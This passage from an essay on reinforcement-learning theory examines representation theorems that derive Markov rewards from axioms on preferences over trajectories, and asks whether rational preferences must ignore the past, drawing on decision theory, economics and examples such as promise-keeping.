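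No plain sum reproduces this. AC and AD require c − d = 2, while BC and BD require c − d = 1. A plain sum cannot reproduce even the order, because the tie between AD and BD implies a = b, and then AC and BC would tie as well.

To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. Take two histories g and h that end in the same state, lotteries L and M over what follows from that state, any other lotteries N and K, and any probability p. Then

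p(g·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(g·M) + (1 − p)K

exactly when

p(h·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(h·M) + (1 − p)K.

They admit this is somewhat hard to interpret. If N and K are the same, independence lets us cancel them, and setting h to be empty recovers memorylessness. If they differ, the agent has to trade the difference between L and M against the difference between N and K, and its choice shows how strongly it prefers L to M.

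Our agent fails this test. Let K be a coin toss between AC and BC, worth 1.5. We offer the agent two gambles on another coin:

- heads gives AC, and tails gives AD
- heads gives AD, and tails gives K

The first gamble is worth 1 and the second 0.75, so the agent takes the first. If the route on heads changes from A to B, the first gamble becomes BC or AD, worth 0.5, while the second becomes BD or K, still worth 0.75. The agent then switches to the second gamble, which cannot happen under additivity.

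The proof that additivity makes every multiplier equal to 1 is short. Take a step t and some continuation τ whose utility isn't 0. An even chance of τ or nothing is obviously as good as an even chance of nothing or τ, since these are the same lottery. Now put t in front of the first item on each side. By additivity, the agent is still indifferent:

½(t·τ) + ½(nothing) ~ ½t + ½τ.

Taking expected utilities and doubling them gives r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) = 1. At the junction, this means an even chance of AC or nothing is exactly as good as an even chance of A alone or C alone. If every continuation of t has utility 0, the multiplier has no effect, so we can set it to 1.

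A simpler condition also works. In an appendix, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention a rule from a 1976 chapter by Richard Meyer. It says that when two histories reach the same state, the agent is indifferent to swapping their continuations. At the junction, the rule makes a coin toss between AC and BD as good as one between AD and BC. The matching agent violates this indifference by the widest possible margin. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use the rule alongside memorylessness, but it seems to be enough without memorylessness. Applying the swap to route A followed by exit C, and to an empty history followed by an empty continuation, directly gives the indifference in the proof above.

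If an additive agent prefers A to B and C to D, it must prefer the whole trip AC to BD, but an agent that is only memoryless can prefer BD. Suppose A earns 0.1, B 0, C 2 and D 1, and the value of whatever follows is multiplied by 0.1 after A and by 1 after B. Then AC is worth 0.3 and BD is worth 1, even though A is worth more than B and C more than D on their own.

An additive agent's preferences are also easier to infer. We can work them all out from how it ranks lotteries over trips from the start, because the utility of C on its own is u(AC) − u(A). For a memoryless agent, this subtraction gives m(A) times the utility of C, and trips from the start can't separate the two factors. For example, doubling the utilities of both exits and halving both routes' multipliers would leave the utility of every trip from the start unchanged.

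Ordinary discounting violates additivity. With γ = 0.9, an even chance of AC or nothing is worth ½(a + 0.9c), while an even chance of A alone or C alone is worth ½(a + c). Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh avoid this by treating the discount as part of the chance that the interaction ends, which raises that chance from q to 1 − γ(1 − q). Whether an agent's preferences count as additive can therefore depend on whether we describe the agent as impatient or as likely to be interrupted.

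### When only the endpoints matter

Some agents care where they end up but not how they got there. Chess is scored this way, whereas gymnastics and figure skating are judged on how the athlete performs. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's path-obliviousness axiom has the same form as additivity, in that we change part of a gamble on both sides. Here we may replace all of L and M, including their starting state, provided the new lotteries give each final state the same probability as the old ones.

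Under this axiom, any two trajectories with the same start and end are equally good. If L is one of the trajectories and M is the other, exchanging them under the axiom shows that the agent likes the first at least as much as the second exactly when it likes the second at least as much as the first. It must therefore be indifferent between them.

The utility then takes the form

u(τ) = φ(end) − φ(start),

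where φ, the potential function, gives one number to each state. For the proof, choose a state s₀ from which the agent can reach every other state, and give it any potential. The potential of another state s is φ(s₀) plus the utility of some trajectory from s₀ to s. It doesn't matter which trajectory we choose, because they are all equally good. Path-obliviousness implies additivity, so utilities add up along a trajectory, and the potential at the end minus the potential at the start is what the trajectory adds.

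A path-oblivious agent is indifferent between routes A and B and gains nothing from any loop that returns it to the same state. The can-collecting robot is therefore not path-oblivious unless its state includes how many cans it has collected.

In the table, the example in each row satisfies that row's condition but not the condition in the row below.

| Condition on coherent preferences | Form of the utility | Example: AC, AD, BC, BD |
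|---|---|---|
| None | Any number for each trajectory | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) > 0 | 2, 0, 1, 0 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(τ) | 5, 2, 4, 1 |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(end) − φ(start) | 3, 0, 3, 0 |

### Temporal indifference

Bowling and colleagues derive nearly the same formula as the memorylessness theorem from a different axiom. They start by observing that preferences over lotteries can express *how much* an agent prefers one thing to another, without reference to utilities.

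Suppose we want to express that an agent prefers L to M by α times as much as it prefers N to K. With a utility function, we would write

u(L) − u(M) = α(u(N) − u(K)).

Moving the negative terms across gives u(L) + αu(K) = u(M) + αu(N). If we divide both sides by 1 + α, the weights on each side add up to 1, so each side is the expected utility of a lottery. The original statement about strengths is therefore the same as an indifference:

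1/(1 + α) L + α/(1 + α) K ~ 1/(1 + α) M + α/(1 + α) N.

The axiom applies this to a step t and what comes after it. It requires that the agent prefer t·L to t·M by γ(t) times as much as it prefers L to M, where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1:

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·L) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) M ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·M) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) L.

When γ(t) = 1, both weights are ½. The agent faces an even chance of L or M and doesn't mind which of them has the step t in front of it, even if L is far better than M. So it doesn't mind a delay to the better one. When γ(t) = ½, the weights are ⅔ and ⅓.

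The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy the four axioms and temporal indifference if and only if there is a reward r with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and every history h that follows it. To prove it in one direction, let L be h and M be the empty history. The axiom then equates u(t·h) with u(t) + γ(t)u(h), once we multiply through by 1 + γ(t), and we call u(t) the reward. In the other direction, the formula implies that u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) is the same number for every h. Setting this number equal for two different continuations and rearranging gives back the axiom.

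The matching agent's preferences violate the axiom at the junction, as before. Let x be how much better C is than D for an agent with no past. The axiom would require γ(A)x = 1 and γ(B)x = −1, but no x satisfies both because γ can't be negative.

The preferences determine the discount function γ, which may be constant, apply no discount, or vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers r and γ by sorting steps taken once and steps taken twice in a row, then finding break-even probabilities. If a step is worth 4 when the agent takes it once and 6 when the agent takes it twice, then by the theorem 6 = 4 + 4γ, so γ = ½. This calculation can't determine γ for a step with a reward of 0, which we would need to follow with a different step or sequence of steps.

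A step can be repeated here because Bowling and colleagues let the agent compare any sequences of observations and actions, even impossible ones such as taking route A twice in a row on the way to the junction. Because their theorem uses this large set of comparisons, it doesn't need to assume a Markov world. Their reward is Markov in that it depends only on the latest observation and action.

The scale of the reward is arbitrary, but its zero point is fixed because the empty history has a utility of 0 in both reward theorems. A positive reward for a step therefore means the agent would rather take the step and stop than have nothing happen.

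Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to the case where a designer has preferences over what the designer observes and a separate agent learns. The designer sends the agent rewards with the discounts already applied, so the signal for each step is its reward times the product of all earlier discounts. If route A has a discount of 1 and route B a discount of ½, the signal for an exit with a reward of 2 is 2 after A and 1 after B. The signal therefore depends on the agent's past, even though the underlying reward depends only on the latest step.

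Critics of the reward hypothesis have generally not disputed the theorem, but they disagree with its proponents about which agents should satisfy its axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the theorem as having settled the hypothesis on its own terms, and uses the axioms to describe how open-ended evolution differs from the pursuit of a fixed objective.

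### A discount of zero

Bowling and colleagues also claim that, for coherent preferences, temporal indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any nonnegative number, and to additivity if γ(t) is fixed at 1. The memorylessness claim has a small gap at γ(t) = 0, which their proof does not cover.

The agent with a multiplier of 0 on route B prefers C alone to D alone but is indifferent between BC and BD, so it violates memorylessness. It still satisfies temporal indifference, because the axiom's weights become 1 and 0, and the axiom then requires only that BC and BD tie.

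Only one direction of the condition still holds when γ(t) is 0. If the agent likes L at least as much as M, then it also likes t·L at least as much as t·M. The converse fails because a discount of 0 removes the difference between L and M.

This half would make the equivalence exact. It implies that if L and M tie, then t·L and t·M tie, so u(t·L) depends only on u(L). Both are expected utilities, so the dependence is a straight line, and its slope can't be negative. Therefore u(t·L) = r(t) + γ(t)u(L), with γ(t) ≥ 0.

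Shakerinava and colleagues adopt a different repair in their 2025 paper. Under their version of memorylessness, each event either leaves every comparison between futures unchanged or makes the agent indifferent between all futures. Events of the second kind have a multiplier of 0 and end the task as far as the agent's preferences are concerned.

This gap matters little because an agent that ignores everything after route B can still follow a memoryless policy, since the exit it prefers after A is as good as any other after B. A discount of 0 also can't produce the matching preference, which requires the comparison between exits to reverse.

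### Preferences over policies

The 2022 and 2023 theorems both build on *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019). Pitis wanted to know whether a rational agent has any reason to discount at a fixed rate. He starts with preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, which he calls prospects, rather than over trajectories, because a trajectory leaves out what else might have happened. An agent may have risked a visit to a dangerous region and been lucky, and it is unclear whether that trajectory should count as good for its outcome or bad for the risk.

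For this to work, he assumes that preferences between prospects don't depend on the time or on the history so far. He calls this Markov preference, and it is the memorylessness assumption in his argument. Like the traveller, the matching agent sticks to its plans, but its preference between "junction, then C" and "junction, then D" depends on how it reached the junction, so it violates Markov preference.

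Pitis then adds three axioms to his version of the usual four:

- If two policies produce the same behaviour from a state, the agent is indifferent between them there. This excludes the counterexample about actions in a state that neither policy reaches.
- The agent ranks later policies the same way just before and just after it takes an action. "Just after" means before chance has decided the next state.
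- If the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

From these he derives a reward and a positive multiplier for every state and action:

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility of following Π from the next state).

The proof again compares two utility functions that must rank options in the same order. The result doesn't imply a fixed discount, which Pitis illustrates with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down a level but can't climb back. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and waiting one step first is worth 70. From the high path, jumping down twice in a row is worth 70, and waiting one step before doing so is worth 60.

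With a fixed discount γ, the one-step delays determine the rewards for staying put. A step along the middle path must earn 70 − 80γ, and a step along the high path must earn 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so for every γ below 1, staying on the middle path forever is better than staying on the high path forever. With γ = 0.9, the two paths have values of −20 and −30 instead of their utilities of 0 and 50. A discount that can vary can match these utilities. For example, a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 on the high path give 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50.

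The agent's preferences in this example depend only on which path it is on, not on its past. No reward with the usual constant discount represents them, so memorylessness does not imply a constant discount.

Pitis also shows that, for any fixed γ below 1, there is exactly one reward whose optimal values match the agent's true utilities under its best policy. On the cliff, with γ = 0.9, this reward is −2 for a step along the middle path and −3 for a step along the high path. An agent that optimises it perfectly jumps down at once, which is right, but an agent that could only choose between staying on the middle path and staying on the high path would choose wrongly.

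His multiplier can even exceed 1. Suppose each attempt to stay on the high path fails half the time and drops the agent to the middle path, where it can still get 80. With a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 1.2, the value U of trying to stay high satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80),

which gives 182.5. The total along the one trajectory that stays high forever would be infinite, but the probability of that trajectory is zero. Earlier economists had argued that multipliers can't exceed 1, because repeating such a step over and over would push utilities beyond any limit. Pitis replies that a rational agent needn't have preferences about impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which White plays the same opening pawn move every turn. This is a fair reply, though it removes comparisons that Bowling and colleagues rely on when their algorithm repeats each step.

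Starting with policies also has a drawback. Pitis concedes that an agent only ever chooses between policies from its current state, so we can't observe how it compares prospects that start in different states. He asks us to imagine making that choice from behind a veil of ignorance. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get an equivalent formula with one additional axiom, where Pitis needs an assumption and two axioms. It is also easier to ask someone about trajectories than about policies.

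### Without continuity

All of these theorems end with a single number for each trajectory because they assume continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues keep completeness, transitivity, independence and their revised memorylessness, and drop continuity. By Hausner's theorem, each trajectory then has a list of numbers in order of priority. The recursive formula survives almost unchanged, except that the reward is now a list and the multiplier is a matrix. With two priorities, it reads

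u₁(t·τ) = r₁(t) + m₁₁(t)u₁(τ)

u₂(t·τ) = r₂(t) + m₂₁(t)u₁(τ) + m₂₂(t)u₂(τ).

The multipliers m₁₁ and m₂₂ are positive unless the step ends the task, in which case the whole matrix is 0. The first number never depends on the second, since a lower priority can't affect a higher one, though the second may depend on the first. The proof is the same as before, except that it uses Hausner's uniqueness result instead of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. So the assumption that the past doesn't matter is independent of the assumption that a single number is enough.

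Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list must be. Shakerinava and colleagues introduce an axiom, called Safety First, for a case that needs exactly two numbers. It says that some outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery that has no chance of it. The agent then first compares the probabilities of avoiding that outcome, and compares ordinary rewards only if those probabilities tie. The agent that won't accept any chance of a collision is an example. If two exits were equally dangerous, it would take the one with the higher reward.

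In the sequential version, the multiplier m₁₁ has to be 1 for every step that doesn't end the task. A disaster a thousand steps from now is therefore as bad as a disaster now, although the agent can still discount its ordinary rewards. Every trajectory that ends in disaster also has the same utility, (−1, 0), regardless of the rewards earned earlier, so an excellent trip that ends in a collision is no better than a dull one that does.

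Shakerinava and colleagues prove that an agent with a list of priorities has a deterministic memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state, as long as the world is finite and m₁₁, m₂₂ and any further diagonal entries of the matrix are below 1. To get this policy, they keep only the actions that are best for the first priority, then repeat for the next. Agents that maximise one total subject to a limit on another have no such guarantee. They may need to choose at random, and their best policy may depend on where they start. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which those agents violate and agents with strict priorities satisfy. The theorem as stated doesn't cover the Safety First case, where m₁₁ = 1, so extending the guarantee to that case would take a further argument.

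## The case that preferences should ignore the past

The representation theorems need memorylessness, or something close to it, to get from coherent preferences to a Markov reward, but that doesn't give an agent any reason to have memoryless preferences. People who use the assumption have offered other reasons for it. If they worked, some of these would show that an agent that cares about its past is irrational, and others only that such an agent is harder to design, plan for or learn about.

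### From a Markov world to memoryless preferences

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's own reason for their axiom is that a state which suffices to predict the future should also suffice to compare futures.

The argument works for an agent that cares only about the future. Such an agent uses the past only to predict what will happen, and in a Markov world the current state already contains all the information it needs for that. But the matching agent, which wants its exit to match its route, cares about the whole trip. It can predict where each exit leads without remembering its route, but it must remember the route to know which exit matches. The argument therefore assumes that only the future has value, and anyone who accepts this has more or less accepted memorylessness already.

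A state that suffices for prediction may not even suffice to evaluate the present. Suppose the state is a car's location, which is enough to predict its later locations. A passenger is carsick, but this doesn't affect where the car goes, so the state is Markov without recording it. A driver who cares about the passenger can't tell from this state how well the trip is going. It seems right to add the passenger's condition to the state, but then we are choosing the state partly by what the driver cares about, and a driver who cares about the route can ask for the route to be included for the same reason.

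Memoryless preferences don't require a Markov world either, since Bowling and colleagues' theorem doesn't assume one. So a Markov world is at best a reason to try memoryless preferences first when modelling an agent.

### Stationarity in economics

Economists had already studied a similar condition for consumption programmes, which are endless sequences listing what someone consumes in each period. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that impatience, a preference for having good things sooner, follows from simpler postulates, at least for broad classes of programmes.

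One of his postulates is stationarity. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, state it as follows. For every consumption α and all programmes x and y,

αx ≿ αy exactly when x ≿ y,

where αx means consuming α first and then following x, one period late. This looks just like memorylessness with α in place of the history, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note the resemblance.

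However, this formula combines two ideas that Koopmans kept apart. He listed stationarity and "the absence of intertemporal complementarity" as separate postulates. As Bleichrodt and colleagues explain, he imposed the formula for only one initial consumption, then added that the ranking of later consumption doesn't depend on what came first. Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, makes the same division for lotteries:

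- *Stationarity*: there is some first consumption that we can put in front of any two lotteries, delaying both by one period, without changing how the agent ranks them.
- *Risk independence*: if the agent ranks two lotteries over later consumption one way after some first consumption, it ranks them the same way after any other.

Both conditions can be applied to the junction, with routes in place of consumption. Suppose the matching agent prefers exit C when it starts at the junction with no past. It still prefers C after route A, so it satisfies stationarity with A as the special first step. But it prefers D after route B, which violates risk independence. Now suppose a driver prefers C when she starts at the junction, but D after either route because she is tired by then. She satisfies risk independence but violates stationarity.

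Memorylessness excludes both agents because it compares every history with no history at all. Only risk independence implies that *which* past an agent has had doesn't matter. Koopmans's stationarity, in his own narrow sense, therefore doesn't support the part of memorylessness that the matching agent violates.

Koopmans's full set of conditions is also stricter than memorylessness in one respect. Memorylessness only restricts how we compare histories that end in the same state, whereas a consumption programme has no states. Suppose someone hates eating the same dinner two nights running. Her ranking of tonight's dinners depends on last night's, so she violates Koopmans's condition ruling out complementarity. But if the state records last night's dinner, her preferences can be memoryless. Pitis makes the related complaint that the focus on streams of consumption or income in economic theories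 of discounting led to assumptions that don't necessarily suit sequential decisions, such as the exclusion of complementarity.

Epstein doesn't defend risk independence as a demand of reason. He presents it as a relaxation of the usual additive model, in which consumption in any set of periods is independent of consumption in all the others. With continuity and some minor conditions, his assumptions give

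U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c)U(y),

where c is the first consumption, y is the rest of the programme, and B(c) is always between 0 and 1. This is the memorylessness theorem's formula with a multiplier below 1. Bleichrodt and colleagues find Koopmans's axioms exceptionally appealing, but they also call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in his model. People often violate it, and these violations led economists to develop alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience is greatest for short delays.

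### Time consistency

The best hope of showing that memorylessness is a rational requirement comes from the idea that an agent should agree with its later self. Write L ≿ₕ M when an agent that has just lived through history h likes continuation L at least as much as M. If h ends in state s, and L and M start from s, we can derive memorylessness from two premises:

- *Time consistency*: L ≿ₕ M exactly when h·L ≿ h·M. The agent ranks the continuations on arrival as it ranked them beforehand, as parts of whole trajectories.
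- *State-only ranking*: L ≿ₕ M exactly when L ≿ M. The agent ranks the continuations on arrival as it would if it had started at s with no past.

Together these premises imply that h·L ≿ h·M exactly when L ≿ M, which is the memorylessness axiom.

Time consistency alone doesn't imply memorylessness, since the matching agent never changes its mind but its preferences still depend on the past. State-only ranking isn't enough either. An agent might prefer BD to BC beforehand but always want exit C once it reaches the junction. If this agent had to take route B, it would want to block exit C before leaving so that it couldn't choose C later.

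An argument for time consistency does not address state-only ranking, which is what the dispute is about. Time consistency is a plausible rational requirement, because an agent that has to guard against its own later choices does seem to have something wrong with it. But the matching agent does not have to guard against its later choices.

I think the best intuitive support for state-only ranking comes from sunk costs. Someone who sits through a terrible film because the ticket was expensive seems to be making a mistake, since the money is gone either way. But this is a mistake only if, by her own standards, the price doesn't affect how good it would be to stay. Someone who values finishing what she starts, and would have said so before buying the ticket, isn't confused about what she can still change. The example is a reason not to give the past weight by accident, but it doesn't show that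 it is wrong to do so on purpose.

Economists have found a similar gap between time consistency and stationarity. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example of preferences about wine that violate stationarity, even though you and your future self agree about whether you should have wine on day 10. He finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. But he notes that several arguments are meant to derive stationarity from time consistency and an apparently harmless background assumption.

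In a result that Schwarz attributes to Halevy, this assumption is invariance. If you now prefer one reward in n days to another in m days, you must also have that preference later, with the days counted from then. Invariance plays much the same role as state-only ranking, and it is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose someone wants wine only on days that follow a day without it. Whether she wants wine tonight depends on whether she drank it yesterday, but the description "wine in zero days" leaves this out. Invariance therefore requires her to have the same preference tonight whether or not she drank wine yesterday.

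An agent can also violate stationarity without caring about past events. In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) argue that a group's combined preferences can't be stationary unless one member dictates them, but can still be time consistent.

Suppose two people discount future rewards by factors of 0.9 and 0.5 a year, and their group values each reward at the average of its discounted values to them. If the group can have 10 units now or 14 next year, it takes the 10, because the 14 are worth only 9.8. If the choice is instead between 10 units in ten years and 14 in eleven, the options are worth about 1.75 and 2.20, so the group prefers to wait for the 14. At that distance, nearly all of the average comes from the more patient member.

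In the tenth year, the group can keep its original weights and wait, which is time consistent, or it can start averaging afresh and take the 10, which is time invariant. To be time consistent, the group has to know the date but nothing else about the past. Memorylessness excludes dependence on the date too, unless the state includes a clock.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested stationarity and time consistency separately by having people choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. At least half of the subjects were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of those who made time-inconsistent choices had stationary preferences. So people can have either property without the other, although the experiments don't show which they ought to have.

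Pitis, who keeps the two premises separate in his own theory, lists four ways to justify the assumption that preferences don't depend on history:

- We can restrict the theory to the very first choice, when the agent has no history.
- The assumption follows from some preference structures, such as the usual objectives in reinforcement learning.
- We can treat it as a constraint on how we build agents, since many standard agents choose on the basis of their current input alone.
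- We can construct an internal state that treats two histories as the same only if the agent's preferences after them agree.

None of these arguments shows that a rational agent must ignore its past. Restricting the theory to the first choice avoids the question. The usual objectives are memoryless because someone chose a Markov reward to begin with. The design constraint concerns only what we can conveniently build. The internal state allows preferences to depend on the past.

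### Planning without memory

The most practical argument for memorylessness is that it makes good decisions easier to find. If an agent has memoryless preferences in a Markov world, it has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh construct this policy by taking, for each state, the first action of a policy that is optimal from that state.

The construction fails for the matching agent, whose preferences aren't memoryless, even though its world is Markov. It can also fail for an agent with memoryless preferences if the world isn't Markov. Suppose exit C leads home after route A but to a dead end after route B, exit D does the reverse, and the state at the junction doesn't record the route. A driver who only wants to get home then has to remember her route, although her preferences over where she ends up are memoryless.

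The construction also needs care when trajectories can be endless. Suppose an agent can either wait, which earns nothing, or stop, which earns 1 and ends the task, and rewards are not discounted. Waiting once and then stopping is an optimal policy, because it also earns 1. But its first action is to wait, and an agent that always waits in this state never earns anything. Stopping at once is a memoryless optimal policy, but the construction may not find it.

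Pitis's axiom about switching policies after n steps excludes this case, because waiting n times and then stopping is worth 1 for every n, while waiting forever is worth 0. He also states his theorem more cautiously, claiming only that if an optimal policy exists, some memoryless policy is optimal too. The condition matters because an agent that can choose any whole number n and earn 1 − 1/n has no best choice.

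With these repairs, the theorem shows that an agent with memoryless preferences loses nothing by forgetting the past, but not that its preferences should be memoryless. Epstein says something similar about his own model, in which a planner divides an economy's output between consumption and investment. Under risk independence, the past affects the planner's later decisions only through accumulated assets, so standard methods of step-by-step planning can be used. Epstein adds that this pattern of decisions is equivalent to risk independence. We therefore can't use it as independent evidence for the assumption.

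Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) show in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* that an optimal policy can exist without memorylessness, at least when there are finitely many actions, observations and time steps. The environment needn't be Markov. In one of their examples, a language model talks with a user whose next message may depend on everything said so far.

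Here, a policy is optimal if no other policy is better from any history that can occur. A deterministic optimal policy exists whenever the agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy half of the independence axiom. Under this half, an agent that likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M still does after we mix the same third lottery into both.

The proof builds a plan backwards, starting with the best last action after every possible history with one step left. Given those choices, it finds the best action for the step before, and so on back to the start. The half of independence that the proof uses ensures that improving what happens after each outcome of a chance event can't make the whole plan worse. For the matching agent, this method gives "C after A, D after B".

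Completeness and transitivity alone don't guarantee that any policy is best at every point. In Colaço Carr and colleagues' counterexample, an agent chooses between two actions, x and y, sees the result of a fair coin toss, and then chooses between x and y again. If heads after a first choice of x is certain, the agent wants as many y's as possible. Otherwise it wants as few as possible. At the start, it can't make heads certain, so its best plan is to choose x both times. But if it chooses x and the coin lands heads, that outcome is now certain, so it wants y. No policy is therefore best both at the start and after heads. The agent's preference between x and y depends on whether heads after a first choice of x is certain or merely possible, which independence forbids.

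The theorem also covers some preferences that no expected reward can represent, even if the reward can depend on the whole history. Suppose a driver prefers trip AC to trip AD, but if there is any chance of a collision, she cares only about how large that chance is. If both trips carry the same small chance of a collision, she is indifferent between them. Her preferences violate continuity and the full independence axiom, but they satisfy the half of independence that the theorem needs, so she still has an optimal policy.

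Memorylessness helps limit how much an agent must remember, but it isn't necessary. Colaço Carr and colleagues consider an agent that retains only some feature of its history, such as its current location or its last few observations. An optimal policy based on this feature exists exactly when all possible histories of the same length with the same feature share at least one optimal action. If the matching agent remembers only that it is at the junction, it has no such policy, because C is the only optimal exit after A and D is the only one after B.

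But suppose another agent can also take a third exit, E. From best to worst, it ranks the exits C, D, E after route A and C, E, D after route B. Its preferences aren't memoryless, yet always taking exit C is optimal. It would need to remember its route only if exit C closed.

Since this condition is hard to check, Colaço Carr and colleagues also give two simpler conditions that together guarantee an optimal policy based on a feature. First, the feature and the next action must determine the probability of each observation, and the new feature must depend only on the old one, the action and the observation. Second, preferences must depend only on how often each feature occurs together with each action, with a weight for each time step. A Markov world satisfies the first condition when the feature is the current state, but this doesn't imply the second.

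Memorylessness also makes it easier to learn what an agent wants. Pitis warns that without strong assumptions about the structure of preferences, we could infer little about future behaviour from past behaviour. If an agent takes exit C after route A, we can't conclude anything about its choice after route B unless we assume some connection between the two. Memorylessness is one such connection, but a preference for exits that match routes is another. If we know an agent has that preference, we can expect D after B once we have seen C after A. Learning requires some assumption about structure, and memorylessness is one of the easiest to work with.

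### Rewards computed from the latest experience

Bowling and colleagues have a different reason for their additional axiom. In the reward hypothesis, reward is a "received" signal, so the agent must observe it, work it out from what it observes, or get it from somebody else. An agent or outside observer with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the whole history, so they look for the conditions under which the latest experience is enough to determine the reward.

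This is a sensible restriction on a reward signal, and they present their axioms as the conditions on goals under which the reward hypothesis holds. A goal that fails to meet them isn't necessarily irrational. A person may reasonably want to split favours evenly among her friends over a lifetime, even if she can't remember them all.

An agent with limited memory can still use some information about the past. The matching agent needs to remember only one bit, the route it took, to work out its reward at the exit. The owner of the can-collecting robot, who minds a run of rescues more than an occasional one, needs only a count. In Bowling and colleagues' own setup, a designer who sends rewards to a separate agent has to keep a running product of all the earlier discounts. A designer who can track that product could also track a count of rescues. The need to compute rewards is therefore a reason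 to prefer goals that require only a short summary of the past, and many goals that depend on the past meet that standard.

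## The case that preferences may depend on the past

### Ordinary goals

Suppose route A passes a friend's house, and a driver who goes that way promises to collect a parcel at exit C. Exit D is the quicker way home. She wants C if she made the promise and D if she didn't, so she ranks AC above AD and BD above BC. We can easily assign the four trips utilities that fit this ranking, so her preferences can satisfy all four axioms. They aren't memoryless, because her preference between the exits reverses with the route. Anyone who thinks rational preferences must be memoryless has to explain what mistake she is making, and it is hard to find one.

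People may care about keeping promises for reasons other than the effects of breaking them. Some of the reasons do lie in the future, since the driver may lose her friend's trust or feel guilty if she breaks her promise. But people also take seriously a promise to someone who has since died and never told anybody about it. Guilt might still explain this. However, someone who keeps a promise only to avoid guilt would be just as happy to forget making it, and many people wouldn't be.

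Taking turns has the same structure. A parent has one treat a week to give to one of two children, and values a two-week period by how many treats the worse-off child gets. The period is worth 1 if each child gets a treat and 0 if one child gets both, so who should get the second treat depends on who got the first.

Suppose a ballot is open for two days and a citizen wants to vote exactly once. On the second day, she prefers voting to staying home if she didn't vote on the first day, and the reverse if she did. Separate rewards for each day can't capture this, because both comparisons concern the second day.

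Designers set artificial agents tasks like this too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), an agent in a simulated office receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing sub-tasks, but only if it completes them in the right order. Economists have also modelled people whose attitude to risk depends on earlier disappointments. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* reviews this and other kinds of history dependence.

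### Tasks without a Markov reward

The 2021 theorem about acceptable policies comes from Abel, Dabney, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants and has to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. Alice can specify her task in three ways:

- *A set of acceptable policies*, each of which must beat every other policy, as in the theorem. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also all be exactly optimal.
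- *An ordering of policies*. The expected returns must put the policies in Alice's order, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- *An ordering of trajectories* of some fixed length. Alice might want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

For each kind, there are some tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, so the acceptable policies are "always up", "always down", "always left" and "always right".

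A step in one of their proofs explains why this task fails. An agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its expected return. If every acceptable policy has a higher expected return than every unacceptable one, an agent that starts with an acceptable policy will pass only through acceptable ones. The agent must therefore be able to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing its action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. But "always up" and "always right" differ in every state, and the policies between them are all unacceptable.

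The matching agent's task fails the same test, since "A, then C" and "B, then D" differ in two states. Abel, Dabney and colleagues use an equivalent task as one of their two main counterexamples. They prove that changing the discount or the world's transition probabilities doesn't help.

The other counterexample is a preference between two policies that differ only in a state neither reaches. The test doesn't detect this case, because a single acceptable policy passes it automatically.

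Bowling and colleagues say the two counterexamples violate different assumptions. The matching task violates temporal indifference, their fifth axiom, while the task with the unreachable state violates an earlier assumption, that preferences between policies follow from preferences between the lotteries those policies produce.

This seems right as long as a goal is about what happens. But an employer may want a cashier who wouldn't steal if she had the chance, even if she never gets one. Lotteries over trajectories can't express that preference, because it is about what the cashier would do. It doesn't depend on the past either, so only the matching task supports the case against memorylessness.

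Abel, Dabney and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists. For each policy, the algorithm calculates how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can solve these inequalities. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare them with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state.

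The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the task's description, but that description can be enormous. For example, three actions and twenty states give about 3.5 billion deterministic policies to rank. If Alice can use only a limited set of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm solves every case.

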